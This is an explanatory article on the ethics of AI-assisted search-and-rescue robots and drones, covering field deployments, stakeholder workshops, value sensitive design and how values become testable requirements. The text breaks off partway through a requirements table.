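# Ethics of AI-assisted search-and-rescue robots: how ethical requirements get built into design

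## What rescue robots do and what is ethically at stake

Rescue robots are ground, aerial or marine vehicles that people use to search for, reach or help others in a disaster. They include small drones, tracked machines that climb over rubble, and uncrewed craft that work on or under water. Their first reported use at a disaster site was in 2001, at the World Trade Center in New York. Responders have since taken them to earthquakes, mudslides, mine accidents, hurricanes and nuclear disasters.

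The ethics of rescue robots concerns how they affect who gets found and how soon, who bears the risks, who sees the pictures, and who is accountable when something goes wrong. Engineers and fire services settle some of these questions through practical decisions, such as setting a drone's flight pattern or buying the drone, even if nobody has stated the questions explicitly.

### The machines and their tasks

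Ground robots usually run on tracks and carry cameras and other sensors into places too tight or too dangerous for a person. Snake robots are a special kind of ground robot. The ones Carnegie Mellon University took to Venezuela after the June 2026 earthquakes are about 1.2 metres long and made of replaceable segments, with a camera at the head, according to Clubic's *Au Venezuela : des robots serpents fouillent les décombres*. Aerial robots, mostly small drones, survey a wide area quickly. Marine robots can inspect what is underwater.

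Drones are the most widely used rescue robots. Trong-Johansen and Huse (2026), in *Disse bruker drone til å finne deg*, report that the Norwegian Red Cross took part in nearly 1,500 searches with drones in 2025, and that volunteers now fly drones in almost every search and rescue operation in the country. Fleets of ground robots are not yet in wide use, so when Zhou, Twardy and colleagues (2026) asked police officers about them for *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search*, the officers had to imagine them.

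Rescue robots are mainly used to collect information, according to iRevolutions (2015), a blog post on humanitarian technology that draws on the roboticist Robin Murphy. The robots described here do not pull people out of the rubble. In Venezuela, the Mexican brigade Topos Tlatelolco flew a drone with a 360-degree view to map the area and choose ways in, as Infobae's *Así es la tecnología que usan los rescatistas mexicanos* (2026) reported. Other robots look for people or let engineers examine a damaged structure before anyone enters it. The Carnegie Mellon team located no survivors in Venezuela, but ruling out a site still helped the crews and reassured relatives, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Snake Robots Support Earthquake Search and Rescue in Venezuela*. Advnture's *The future of mountain rescue* also mentions drones that deliver supplies to mountaineers and a trial on Everest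 with 15-kilogram loads.

### How a search runs

Rescue organisations that adopt robots already have their own ways of searching. An incident commander is in charge of the response at a disaster site. *Robotics in Search and Rescue (SAR) Operations*, a 2023 paper on ethics and design, lists four steps in the response: a first search and assessment, a targeted search, locating and identifying victims, and assistance. In practice the steps overlap.

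Zhou and colleagues interviewed eight officers from five agencies in Virginia about searches for people missing in towns, which differ in detail from searches of collapsed buildings. Patrol officers fill in a standard form about the missing person, and detectives then have up to two hours to add the person's history and check the critical facts. The commander divides the map into zones, starting from the person's last known location, and gives each zone to a team. Team leaders split the zones into small sectors or directions for individual searchers. Teams report clues, sightings and empty sectors to the commander, who revises the plan. Zhou and colleagues conclude that software that computes one optimal route is seldom much use here, because the plan changes whenever a team reports.

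### Who steers, and what AI does

In teleoperation, a human steers the robot from a distance, movement by movement. Autonomy means the robot carries out a function without a human command for each step. In shared control, the human and the software each handle part of the same job. With the snake robots, for example, the operator drives with a video-game controller while software coordinates the body segments.

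*Robotics in Search and Rescue (SAR) Operations* sorts robots into teleoperated, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous ones, and finer scales exist. But a buyer learns rather little from one label for the whole machine, so it is safer to describe the autonomy of each specific function. For example, a drone may mark warm shapes in its images by itself while a pilot decides every turn of its flight. A missed person and a collision are then failures of quite different parts of the system.

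Rescuers in the field use AI mostly to analyze images. In September 2024 the climber Nicola Ivaldo disappeared in the Italian Alps, and more than fifty rescuers searched on foot and by helicopter for about a week before snow stopped them. In July 2025 drones took over 2,600 photographs of the area in five hours, and software marked a few red pixels that turned out to be the dead man's helmet. Trud's *Червен пиксел в снега*, a summary of a BBC report, notes that the rescuers have used AI on such images since 2023. The software also picks out rocks and litter, and drones do worse over forest and in bad weather, according to the same article. People checked the software's finding before a helicopter was sent. The drone pilot Saverio Isola, quoted in NDTV's *Hiker Missing For Nearly A Year Found After AI Spots His Helmet*, described going back at dawn to see whether the red spot was a helmet.

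Detection can also run on board during the flight. In New South Wales, Australia, a fire and rescue service drone located two lost hikers alive in the dark and alerted its operators, who spoke to the men through its loudspeaker and guided ground crews to them. The service's regional duty commander said AI had cut the rescue to hours when it would probably have taken days. But Al Jazeera's *شاهد.. طائرة ذكاء اصطناعي تنقذ رجلين ضلا في جبال أستراليا خلال ساعات*, citing the Guardian, reports that the hikers had also shone a red light from a phone at the drone, so it is unclear from this case how much the software contributed.

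AI has begun to sort buildings by damage as well. In *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025) describe what they believe is the first such system for drone images in operational use, after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in Florida. Drone crews at recent disasters had delivered between 47 and 369 gigabytes of images a day, more than the experts at the scene could review. The system assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes, and people inspected every output before emergency managers received it. This inspection was important because the model scored only 0.554 out of 1 on macro F1 for disasters absent from its training data, while random guessing scored 0.175. Macro F1 accounts for both missed cases and false ones, averaged over the five classes of damage. The team does not yet have meaningful figures on whether the system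 improved the response.

More ambitious functions are still being researched. Trud mentions an Italian algorithm that would combine drone control with live image analysis, and simulations of how lost people move that would map where to search first. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) comes from a Dutch project on drone swarms in which tasks would shift between operator and machines according to the operator's mental load. In the three fielded cases, the software flagged something in an image and people decided what to do about it.

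### What is hard before any robot arrives

Specialised foreign squads arrived two days after the Venezuelan earthquakes. Caracas Chronicles' *Venezuelans Search for Survivors With the Only Help Available* (2026) describes a mother searching the ruins for her husband and two children without help from the state. Rescuers regard the first 96 hours as the best chance of finding people alive. When those hours had passed, residents in many of the worst-hit places were still searching the rubble on their own, according to Newsbeast's *Έτσι «ξετρυπώνουν» τους ζωντανούς κάτω από τα χαλάσματα της Βενεζουέλα*.

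When there are too few teams and too little time, someone has to decide which building to search first, who waits, and how much danger a crew should accept for a person who may already be dead. Doctors and nurses have professional codes for such choices, but responders without a medical role have far less guidance. Smaller emergencies involve the same rationing. The Virginia officers told Zhou and colleagues that a commander can draw on other units only if a case is officially classed as "critical missing".

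This scarcity is also the main moral argument for using robots. *Why It is Unethical NOT to Use Robots for Disasters* (2015), a post from the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR), objects to panel discussions that dwell on weapons and lost jobs, and argues that leaving existing robots unused in disasters is itself unethical. If a robot finds people sooner or spares a rescuer a dangerous climb, refusing to use it also harms people. But if it breaks down, the crew loses time it needed for the rescue, and the Carnegie Mellon team did have equipment failures in Venezuela. The duty to use a robot therefore depends on evidence of how well that machine works in the conditions at hand.

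### Seven concerns from six papers

In 2021, Battistuzzi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa published a scoping review of research on the ethics of rescue robots. Scoping reviews map how much work exists on a subject and what it covers, usually without grading its quality. The researchers searched five databases for "ethics" together with "rescue robot" or "disaster robot" and got 429 results, of which six papers passed screening. Most of the six used scenarios or simulations. Only one studied real deployments, and it covered two, one of them in a highly controlled setting.

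The reviewers drew seven themes from these six papers. Fairness was the most common, appearing in four. Brandão and colleagues, for instance, imagined a drone that must recharge at a base in the city centre. If mostly students live in the centre, the drone finds many people quickly but is late to reach the older residents, who are less likely to survive.

Commanders and families may expect too much of a robot, sending it to a job it cannot do or hoping for rescues that will not come. Press accounts encourage these false expectations. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI-Assisted Drone Search Locates Missing Mountaineer in Italian Alps* (2026) credits software with identifying Ivaldo's body after "months of unsuccessful human searches", when the searchers had had about a week before the snow. Trust is also at issue, because members of a rescue crew who have trained together can predict one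 another, whereas an autonomous robot may surprise even its designers.

Labour replacement refers to the expectation, voiced in workshops, that robots will take over the most dangerous rescue jobs. A medic who meets victims only through a robot may find it harder to judge who needs treatment first. Privacy is at stake when a robot records victims' bodies and wrecked homes while it looks for survivors. On responsibility, the reviewers describe a robot that causes harm while no human supervises it, which leaves it unclear whether the operator, the software developer or the manufacturer is responsible. Safety includes avoiding collisions and also avoiding frightening a wounded person who is alone under a collapsed building when the robot appears.

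These themes reflect what academics had written in English up to about 2020. A theme's frequency in six papers does not indicate how often the problem arises at a disaster site. The search terms were also narrow and did not include "drone". Wang and colleagues (2021) reviewed the literature on humanitarian drones separately the same year.

*HRI Challenges Influencing Low Usage of Robotic Systems in Disaster Response*, a later paper from 2024, adds the treatment of the dead to the list. It reports that people feel robots handle bodies with too little respect, and that this criticism makes rescue teams reluctant to use them for that work. Longo objects to the form of such lists because he thinks many of the hardest problems arise where levels meet, for example when a legal principle of human control becomes a checklist, and the checklist becomes a button that a tired operator has to press.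 In such cases, having a human somewhere in the process is not enough. His argument is a critical reading of the literature with worked examples, so it is more a hypothesis about where problems arise than a finding about how often they occur.

### Why the work starts at the design stage

In 1980 David Collingridge described a dilemma about controlling technology. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they know too little about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, changing it has become slow and expensive.

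Some rescue robots are at the early end of this dilemma and others are at the late end. The snake robots are research prototypes, and their makers returned from Venezuela with notes for the next deployment. In Norway, drones are already a routine part of almost every search, so a change in how they work would have to reach many volunteers and their training. Longo describes how a decision made during development about which alerts an operator sees becomes part of procedures and can shape an organisation's practice for years.

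Ethical questions can be left to the incident commander only if the robot has been tested enough for the commander to judge its risks. *Exploring the ethical sensitivity of Ph.D. students in robotics* (Battistuzzi, Grassi and Sgorbissa, 2024) reports how students at the University of Genoa responded to a case in which an engineer offers a commander a drone that can land on water, but admits to having little experience with water landings. Of the 13 students who reached this case, nine saw an ethical problem. Two of the other four reasoned that a commander who knows the risks can weigh them and decide. Another student pointed out that nobody had tested the drone enough for the commander to decide well. The study was small and covered one department, but the student's point holds generally, because a commander in the middle of a disaster cannot run tests that the designer could have run months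 before.

Work at the design stage does not remove Collingridge's dilemma, because foresight is still partly guesswork. Amigoni and Schiaffonati, whose paper is the only one of the six to study real deployments, therefore want to combine this work with gradual introduction, in which people watch a robot in limited real use and revise the design as they learn.

Designers need three terms to turn a moral concern into engineering. A value is something people hold important, such as safety, privacy or fairness. A norm is a rule about how to respect that value in a given situation. A requirement is a testable property that the robot or its use must have. For the drone based in the city centre, the value is fairness. A norm might be that nobody should wait longer for a search merely because they live far from the charging station. A requirement might then be that, in simulated missions over the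 city's real population map, the share of residents over 70 whom the drone reaches in the first hour must be within five percentage points of the share for everyone else. Someone still has to justify the age threshold, the one-hour limit and the five-point margin, and people who accept the norm may well disagree about all three.

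## Finding out whose interests the robot affects

Designers use value sensitive design to identify what matters to stakeholders and account for it throughout the design. Stakeholders are the people who use the robot or are affected by it, including trapped people and their families. The method combines conceptual study of what a value means, empirical study of what people say and do, and technical study of how the robot supports or hinders that value.

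Direct stakeholders operate the robot or work with its output, like the pilot and the incident commander. Indirect stakeholders do neither, but the robot still affects them, like the person under the rubble, her brother waiting at the cordon, and the neighbour whose bedroom the camera films through a missing wall. A design team will meet the direct stakeholders in the course of its work, but it has to seek out the indirect ones.

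### The procedure

*Empirical Investigation of Values Affected by AI Systems for Fire Services* (Mioch, Aldewereld and Neerincx, 2024) describes a five-step version of the procedure that a rescue service could copy.

1. List the stakeholders. Participants spend five minutes writing down, alone, everyone who would interact with the system, everyone it would affect, and anyone with an interest in its success or failure. They work alone so as not to influence one another. The group then combines the lists and picks the most relevant stakeholders.
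2. Present concrete scenarios. The first group consisted of incident commanders who knew AI from innovation projects. The later participants did not, so the researchers added a short introduction to what AI can and cannot do and two scenarios set a few years ahead.
3. Collect benefits and harms. Participants write the effects they expect on sticky notes, again alone, and then everyone reads theirs out.
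4. Map the effects to values. An analyst asks which value lies behind each note. If a firefighter writes that the commander would see her stress level all day, the value might be privacy, or it might be her physical well-being.
5. Return the result. Participants look at the map and correct it. The first group also added effects at this stage.

The last step can reveal that an analyst has misread a note. It is much less useful for correcting a mistake in the first step, because stakeholders the group dropped from the list are usually not there to object. Designers who use value sensitive design are therefore expected to justify whom they count as most strongly affected.

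### A matrix for an earthquake drone

The usual way to record the results is an ethical matrix, a table with stakeholders in the rows and values in the columns. Each cell lists the good or bad effects the technology may have on one stakeholder group with respect to one value.

Suppose a fire service wants to fly a small camera drone over a town after an earthquake and use software to mark possible people in the images. The entries below are guesses a design team might bring to its first workshop. A plus stands for a benefit and a minus for a harm.

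| Stakeholder | Well-being | Privacy | Fairness | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapped people | + Crews may arrive sooner. − Rotor noise may cover calls for help. | − The camera films them injured. | − People deep under concrete do not show in the images, so crews may go first to those who do. | − They cannot object to how the search runs. |
| Relatives | + They may get news earlier. − A drone overhead may raise false hopes. | − Strangers may see pictures of their dead. | − Families without contacts may have less say in where it flies. | + A map of searched streets helps them decide where to look. |
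| Residents digging on their own | + Pilots can warn them of unstable walls. − A falling drone can injure them. | − The images show who entered which house. | − The images go to official crews only. | − Officials may use the images to order them away. |
| Search crew | + They climb fewer unstable ruins. | − Footage may expose their mistakes. | No clear effect. | − Marks on a screen may come to decide where they go. |

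The team should not add up the pluses and minuses, because one plus may represent a life saved. The matrix is useful because the team has to consider every cell, including those it would otherwise have skipped. It can also show that a row is too coarse. Here the fairness entry for trapped people suggests splitting their row in two, since the drone helps people visible from the air but may delay help for those who are buried.

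Every entry also depends on what the drone is compared with. If the team fills in a second matrix for the same search without the drone, it can list the trapped person's longer wait as a harm. This is the easiest way to take into account CRASAR's argument that it is unethical to leave working robots unused.

The matrix doesn't show which value should take priority when two conflict. In *A robot with human values*, Giesbers, Rijswijk and colleagues met this problem when they applied value sensitive design to a robot for the agri-food sector. The method broadened the technical researchers' view of what the robot had to satisfy, but one of the five constraints the paper reports is that it was unclear how to deal with conflicting values.

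### What rescue workers told researchers

Harbers, de Greeff and colleagues held value workshops with rescue workers as part of TRADR, a European research project on rescue robots, and described them in *Exploring the Ethical Landscape of Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue* (2017). According to Battistuzzi and colleagues, there were three workshops, with 23 firefighters in total. The stakeholders selected as most relevant included the emergency services, victims, local authorities, the electricity company, the press and onlookers. The values identified for firefighters were personal safety, the safety of others, access to information, well-being, effectiveness, ease of use and authority.

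Several of these values conflict. A robot that takes over a dangerous job protects the firefighter, but it may leave the crew less aware of the situation and less able to move things by hand. People may also expect too little of a robot and leave it in the van, wasting a scarce resource.

Harbers and colleagues think the loss of privacy need not be a dilemma, because the benefits of information in a rescue far outweigh the harm if the information stays within professional rescue organisations and is used only for the rescue. They admit that this takes particular care in the chaos of a disaster. The condition is also hard to meet when volunteers fly the drones, as in Norway. The victims, whose privacy is at stake, had no part in weighing the benefits against the harm.

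Mioch and colleagues ran three two-hour focus groups with eleven people: five incident commanders, three firefighters, two dispatchers and a human resources professional. The second and third groups discussed two scenarios. In the first, a storage tank is on fire, and AI uses sensors worn by the firefighters to warn the commander about their stress and position. In the other, a tank truck has been in a road accident, and AI reports the spill and advises the dispatcher on what to send. Each scenario had a second version in which the AI did more by itself. The researchers sorted the comments into 28 codes and then into 13 themes, of which seven were human values and six were demands on the AI, such as reliability and transparency.

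Participants expected mostly good effects on physical and psychological well-being. They thought better information would make operations safer and monitoring might catch stress early. But they named only harms for five other values: self-determination, professional identity, informed consent, privacy and trust.

One complaint about self-determination was that dispatchers could lose tasks and decisions to the software. Firefighters worried that a system with years of their data would advise on whether they were fit for deployment, leaving others to decide about their careers. Commanders might no longer feel that their decisions were their own. Participants also objected to letting software pick the best team for a job, because commanders sometimes put people on a team so those people can learn.

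No participant mentioned a benefit for self-determination, probably in part because of how the scenarios were written. The researchers designed them to bring out tensions between values, and gave the AI more autonomy in the second versions to sharpen the ethical issues. Participants might have answered differently if a scenario had shown a drone giving a crew its own view of the fire, so that the crew did not have to wait for instructions. Mioch and colleagues call for research into why participants saw only negative effects on some values. They also suspect that software for making decisions threatens self-determination more than rescue robots do. Participants said drones would make them feel safer, but sharing a space with ground vehicles could make them feel less safe.

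Zhou and colleagues asked their Virginia police officers, who ranged from detectives to a major, a narrower question about what fleets of cheap ground robots could do in a search. In sessions of about 90 minutes, the researchers showed an example of robots patrolling a campus and asked questions such as how the officers would deploy three robots in a residential area. They took notes instead of recording the sessions to respect confidentiality, so some nuance may have been lost.

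The officers said they start a search from what is typical of people like the missing person, then adjust it to the individual's habits and what the family tells them. People with dementia tend to be either "hiders", who turn up behind houses or in small rooms, or "walkers", and one officer estimated that about half of missing older adults are found on or near pavements. Children are drawn to water, and autistic or non-verbal people are expected to move between a few familiar places. Witnesses often get the colour of clothing wrong, so officers prefer a photograph or doorbell camera footage.

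The officers' main problems were too few staff, constant replanning, people who do not fit the standard profiles, and fatigue. One officer said that "even small reductions in workload matter." Zhou and colleagues conclude that robots should take on repetitive tasks, such as sweeping a pavement or rechecking the edge of a pond, and leave officers to interview families, coordinate units and negotiate access to property. A robot that needs constant steering would not reduce the officers' workload. Software should present a possible sighting as a lead for a person to check, and broad face recognition raises legal and community concerns. These limits come mostly from the researchers' interpretation of the sessions, and few are attributed to particular officers. A buyer should treat them as well-informed proposals and discuss them with its own crews.

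### Fitting the robot to the crew

Van Manen, Smits and Fosch-Villaronga developed concerns like these into a general argument in a 2025 commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to Leiden University's summary, *Firefighting robots must be developed responsibly*, experienced crews rely heavily on intuition, teamwork and awareness of the situation, and many firefighters are sceptical of new technology. A robot designed without regard for how crews work may disrupt the operation it is meant to help. The three researchers therefore want designers to consider social, ethical and legal questions alongside technical ones from the outset, and to centre the design on the interaction between person and robot.

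The commentary presents an argument and a framework but no trial of robots designed this way. Other evidence is consistent with its argument. Robohub's *The future of rescue robotics* reports that field operators see robots as tools to support them rather than autonomous systems to replace them, and value three-dimensional maps of the disaster scene.

Crews can be wrong, however, and a robot that always matches their intuition will not correct them. If a crew habitually skips a kind of building where people do survive, a useful robot would prompt them to search it. A robot's fit with the crew is good evidence that they will use it, but weaker evidence that it will help victims.

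### Searching for harms with guide words

A workshop depends on what its participants happen to think of. *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) offers a more systematic way to look for harms. It adapts HAZOP ("hazard and operability"), an established safety engineering technique in which a team takes a system's functions one by one and uses guide words to ask how each might deviate and what would follow.

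EHAZOP has seven guide words: more, less, early, late, opposite, in addition and never. The team combines each with a function of the robot, and sometimes also with a characteristic such as its size or degree of autonomy. This produces questions such as "What if the robot does this later than the user expects?" Not every combination makes sense, and participants may interpret the words freely.

The trial used Ari, a humanoid robot, in a house for robotics research at the University of Hertfordshire. In one of its assumed functions, Ari monitors the user's activity and face, infers that she may be lonely and offers a video call with a relative. Under "more", participants imagined Ari misjudging her mood so persistently that she began to doubt her own feelings. Under "opposite", they thought of cultures in which people withdraw from company at certain times, so the offer would be disrespectful.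 The analysis of two functions and the robot's physical design produced 21 entries, some of which repeated the same hazard in a different setting. BS 8611, the British standard on the ethical design of robots, did not include two of the hazards.

The five participants were the paper's five authors, and Menon and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the results. They believe the method would suit people whom technologists have traditionally left out, but no such people took part in the trial.

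A rescue service using EHAZOP would have to change the method as well as the robot it is applied to. EHAZOP defines a hazard by the gap between what a user expects and what the robot does, and a woman trapped under a collapsed house has no expectations of a drone she doesn't know about. For her, the team would have to ask, "What if this happens later than she needs it?" They would also have to ask this about several people at once, because they can only detect unfairness by comparing one person's wait with another's. And they would have to add disaster conditions, such as a lost radio link or an aftershock.

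The words "late", "never", "more" and "in addition" can each be applied to the function "the software marks a possible person in an image" to suggest what might go wrong. "Late" could mean that the mark reaches the commander after the nearest crew has left. "Never" could mean that the software misses someone covered in grey dust, and the commander might then count the sector as empty. "More" could mean that the software marks so many rocks that crews stop checking. "In addition" could mean that the image also shows a neighbour's living room.

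Some ground robots do give a trapped person something to use. CRASAR's *The Taiwan Earthquake* describes experiments in which a small robot carried tubing to supply a survivor with water, and doctors used a robot to talk to the survivor and assess injuries. Getting someone out can take four to ten hours, and over that time the person will come to expect things of the robot. EHAZOP's original question therefore applies directly to cases such as the voice stopping or the robot backing away to help someone else.

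### The people missing from the workshops

The three workshop studies and the EHAZOP trial had 47 participants in total: 23 firefighters, 11 fire-service staff, 8 police officers and 5 researchers. None took part as a survivor or a relative.

The small number of participants is the lesser problem, because these studies try to find out which concerns exist, and one dispatcher can raise a concern that a survey of thousands would have missed. The studies cannot show how common a concern is or that their lists are complete, and the lists differ. Mioch and colleagues heard a good deal about self-determination and professional identity, which Harbers and colleagues had not identified, but nothing about robots replacing workers, which participants in the earlier workshops had raised. In a later paper, *Supporting Responsible Human-AI Cooperation for Emergency Responders*, Mioch (2025) still describes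 it as unclear which values such systems should support and how.

Who takes part matters more. Participants in Mioch and colleagues' groups listed victims as stakeholders, but the list of priorities included citizens in general, not victims as a separate group. Participants raised informed consent for firefighters, who might not be told what happens to their data. The resulting table has no entry under informed consent for citizens, although the same systems would collect their video images and location. Most of the effects participants named concerned firefighters, commanders and dispatchers, who were in the scenarios and, for the most part, in the groups.

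Fairness is an even clearer case. In Battistuzzi and colleagues' review, the three papers that discussed fairness to victims were based on theory, simulations or case studies, with no stakeholders consulted. The one paper that drew on a workshop and raised fairness discussed it for rescuers, because men, who traditionally do the riskiest work, might be the first to lose it to robots. Fairness did not come up in Mioch and colleagues' groups, and it is not among the themes the reviewers found in Harbers and colleagues' work. So a team that relied on these professional workshops alone could have built the drone that reaches the students first and the older residents last, without anyone objecting.

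Defenders of the method can argue that professionals speak for victims well enough. Rescuers have met many trapped people and their job is to help them, whereas future victims can't be identified in advance. Recalling a disaster in a workshop may also distress survivors. There is some support for this argument in the studies. Mioch and colleagues' participants pointed out that emergency callers need a person to hear them, and Harbers and colleagues, who held their workshops with rescuers, reported the concern about frightening trapped victims.

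Still, proxies work best when they want the same things as the people they represent. Rescuers and victims both want the victim found quickly, but they may disagree about how much danger a crew should accept, or whether a family may see footage of a failed search. Rescuers have their own stake in those questions. Proxies also miss things that only someone in the situation would think of. After a mine accident in the 2000s, trapped miners asked whether rescuers could lower them an MP3 player, and researchers later built music into a robot meant to keep survivors company.

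Designers can consult people before a disaster happens. Residents of an earthquake zone can say whether they would accept a drone filming their homes, and what they would want it to do if it found them. Carers, and people in the early stages of dementia, can comment on the profiles that police use to search for people with dementia. Mioch and colleagues plan to hold sessions with citizens in later work. They also want designers to check workshop results against published ethical principles, which would have added fairness, a concern nobody at the workshop mentioned.

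Survivors' testimony has its own bias, because it comes only from people who were rescued or got out by themselves. People who died after a crew passed them over cannot describe what the robot missed. To learn about those cases, a team also has to include bereaved relatives and the neighbours who were digging before any official crew arrived.

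## Turning values into requirements that can be tested

Workshops give a design team a list of values, but a value such as "psychological well-being" is too abstract to build or inspect directly. The team has to decide what the value requires inside a collapsed building, what the robot must therefore do there, and how to check that it does.

### The values hierarchy

The usual tool for turning values into requirements is the values hierarchy, which the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed in 2013. It has values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. One value usually branches into several norms, and each norm into several requirements. Testing comes later in van de Poel's account of design, but it helps to write each test alongside its requirement. If nobody can think of a way to test a requirement, it is probably still a norm.

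Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, distinguishes conceptualisation, clarifying what a value means in general, from specification, working out what it requires in a particular setting. He illustrates the difference with privacy. If privacy means secrecy, a system should collect as little personal data as possible. If it means control, people must be able to decide what they share. If it means that information should go only where people would find it appropriate, designers have to regulate who receives what. The choice matters for a rescue robot because an unconscious person cannot decide what to share, but a rule that her image goes to the medics and not to the press still protects her.

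A team can check the hierarchy from the top down. For each value, it asks whether the norms are a fitting response and whether together they are enough. For each norm, it tries to imagine a robot that meets every requirement under it and still violates the norm. If the only requirement under "the person is not startled" limits the loudness of the motor, a quiet robot that shines a searchlight in the person's face would meet the requirement and still startle them, so the team has to add another.

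To check from the bottom up, the team asks what value a requirement serves. Suppose a purchasing document requires continuous video. The operator needs video to steer and the medic needs it to examine the patient, but once the robot has parked beside a trapped person for the night, neither may need it every second. The team can then relax the requirement to save battery power. If nobody can name a value that a requirement serves, the team should remove it.

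Since people can accept a norm and still disagree about the requirements, the team should write down its reason for each step from value to requirement, as well as the result. It also has to judge the values themselves. Van de Poel points out that discrimination does not become morally valuable because some people find it important to treat others differently based on race. If residents at a workshop wanted crews to search for locals before migrant workers, the designers would have to record that wish and refuse to build it in.

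### What each method adds

Value sensitive design is good at finding values and the tensions between them, but it gives less help with turning them into requirements. To address this, Mohabir's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Adding Ethical Values to Situated Cognitive Engineering* (2013), combines it with situated cognitive engineering, a method in which designers place each requirement in a use case and justify it by a claim about its effect. For a robot's voice, the claim might be that a trapped person is less afraid when she knows what is making the noise. An unfavourable claim might be that the voice drowns out her calls.

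The claim is a valuable addition because an experiment can refute it. It might show that people who hear the robot are just as frightened as before even when it speaks exactly as required, which would mean that meeting the requirement does not uphold the value behind it.

Eleven people tried Mohabir's software for keeping track of these links. They found five of his six additions useful, including diagrams that showed which links were still missing, but several created too much work. The participants judged a design tool, so the result does not show that the method produces better robots.

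Some requirements have to apply to the crew instead of the machine. *Designing Adjustable Work Agreements for Hybrid Intelligent Disaster Management* (Leijnse, 2021) combined value sensitive design with a related engineering method to write "work agreements" for fire crews. An agreement states who owes what to whom. For example, it can specify whom the software must notify when the wind changes, in what form, and whether a task should pass from a firefighter to a robot. Eleven specialists in human-machine teams and thirteen firefighters contributed. Based on participants' assessments and a computer simulation, Leijnse concluded that such agreements would probably improve team performance.

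Care-centred value sensitive design starts from the practice of caring for someone. Van Wynsberghe (2013), in *A method for integrating ethics into the design of robots*, used it to propose the "wee-bot", a robot that would collect and test urine samples from children with cancer. Designers describe the setting, the care, the people involved and the type of robot, and draw on values such as attentiveness and responsiveness. A rescuer who finds a trapped woman also looks at her, answers her and perhaps holds her hand. If designers list only "locate the victim" as the task, their robot will leave out the rest of this care.

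Cawthorne and Robbins-van Wynsberghe (2020), in *An Ethical Framework for the Design, Development, Implementation, and Assessment of Drones*, add a level of five principles above the values. Four come from medical ethics (doing good, avoiding harm, respecting self-determination, and justice), and the fifth, explicability, means that people can understand how the system works. In their main example, a healthcare drone has to land precisely without invading anyone's privacy, so it uses sonar instead of a camera. They also recommend "capability caution", or giving a machine no more abilities than its task needs.

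A rescue service can borrow the structure, but it should be careful with the example and the advice, because a search drone needs its camera and disasters produce tasks that nobody planned for. Cawthorne and Robbins-van Wynsberghe also limit their framework to drones that help clinicians without direct contact with the patient. For robots that do have direct contact, they recommend van Wynsberghe's care-centred method. A service with both kinds of machine could therefore use the framework for a drone overhead and the care-centred method for a ground robot that stops beside a victim.

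Chitikena, Sanfilippo and Ma reported in *Robotics in Search and Rescue (SAR) Operations* that they had found no earlier work that explicitly built ethics into the design of rescue robots. Their framework has four groups of ethical issues: the robot's autonomy, society's relationship with robots, contact between robot and human, and data. It connects these issues to design choices in hardware, control and software. For example, rigid joints can injure a person, which is a reason to use soft or elastic ones. The way a snake robot moves may frighten people, so the controller should take the victim into account when selecting movements. Secure communication protocols protect the data.

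This is the most useful of the frameworks for deciding which engineer has to deal with which concern, but it does not provide tests. The paper contains fifteen open questions, including what rights a snake robot should have, and its design advice gives no numerical limits for contact with victims.

IEEE 7000 is a standard for organisations, published in September 2021 by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. As IEEE (2021) describes it, the process has these main parts:

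1. Describe how people will use the system and in what setting.
2. Draw out ethical values with selected stakeholders and put them in order of priority.
3. Turn the values into ethical requirements.
4. Design the system according to the ethical risks.

The organisation communicates openly with stakeholders and keeps each value traceable through the whole process. In April 2026, IEEE listed the standard as active, with no current project in the responsible working group. It has also been an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, since November 2022.

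The standard gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for values such as fairness and privacy (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022). If a supplier claims to have followed it, a buyer should therefore be able to ask the supplier to show how each value led to each requirement, but the claim does not mean that the robot will pass the buyer's tests.

### A trapped person meets a robot

A woman trapped under a collapsed block of flats might lie in the dark for fourteen hours, then hear scraping and the whine of a motor before a bright light shines into her eyes.

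The value here is the trapped woman's psychological well-being, and two norms follow from it. The robot should not startle her, and she should know that help is coming. The message must also be true, so if the commander has not yet decided to dig for her, the robot may tell her that rescuers know where she is but must not promise that they are on their way.

Robin Murphy, who directed CRASAR, explained in Live Science's *Behind The Scenes* why a robot's encounter with a survivor can go wrong. Robots don't make eye contact or change their tone of voice, and they enter people's personal space. Behavior that is annoying for a minute becomes a serious problem for someone stuck with it for ten hours.

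*Responses to Robot Social Roles and Social Role Framing* (Groom, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2011) tested how a rescue robot should talk. In the study, 84 students watched a news report about a tornado, imagined that they were trapped, and interacted on their own computers with a simulated robot that had a screen and a voice. Some students heard a human controller speaking through the robot. Others heard the robot call itself "I" and either pass on the controller's information or present the information as its own. Some students also received an explanation of the robot's role beforehand.

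A robot with a social identity made the students feel less afraid but more isolated, even though the researchers had expected it to provide companionship. Explaining the robot's role increased trust. These results suggest that the robot should introduce itself, explain what it is for and then connect the woman to a human rescuer, although Groom and colleagues did not test that sequence. The students also received their explanation while sitting safely at a computer, whereas a trapped person can only get one from the robot itself, preferably before she sees it.

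People can trust a robot too much. Cawthorne and Robbins-van Wynsberghe cite research in which people followed a robot's instructions in an emergency even when the instructions were unsafe.

Researchers have also tested real robots with 128 participants in a dark, confined mock disaster site. People were calmer when the robots used expressive cues such as movement, posture, colour and sound. This line of work has led to recommendations for smooth acceleration and braking, and for blue light around the robot. It also divides the space around a person into an intimate zone up to 0.46 metres, a personal zone up to 1.22 metres and a social zone up to 3.66 metres.

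The table lists five requirements derived from the two norms. All its thresholds are illustrative. The 1.2-metre threshold comes from the edge of the personal zone, and the other figures are placeholders that a team would have to replace with values from trials.

| Subject | Requirement with illustrative threshold | Test with volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Voice announcement | The robot speaks before it comes into view, at least 3 metres away. It says that it is a robot, who sent it and what will happen next. | Volunteers lie in a dark mock void with recorded site noise. At least 90% can repeat all three points. |
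| Language | The message plays in the three most common local languages within 20 seconds. The operator can switch language within 5 seconds of a reply. | Native speakers of each language, some with hearing loss, say what they understood. At least 90% in each group have the main point right. |
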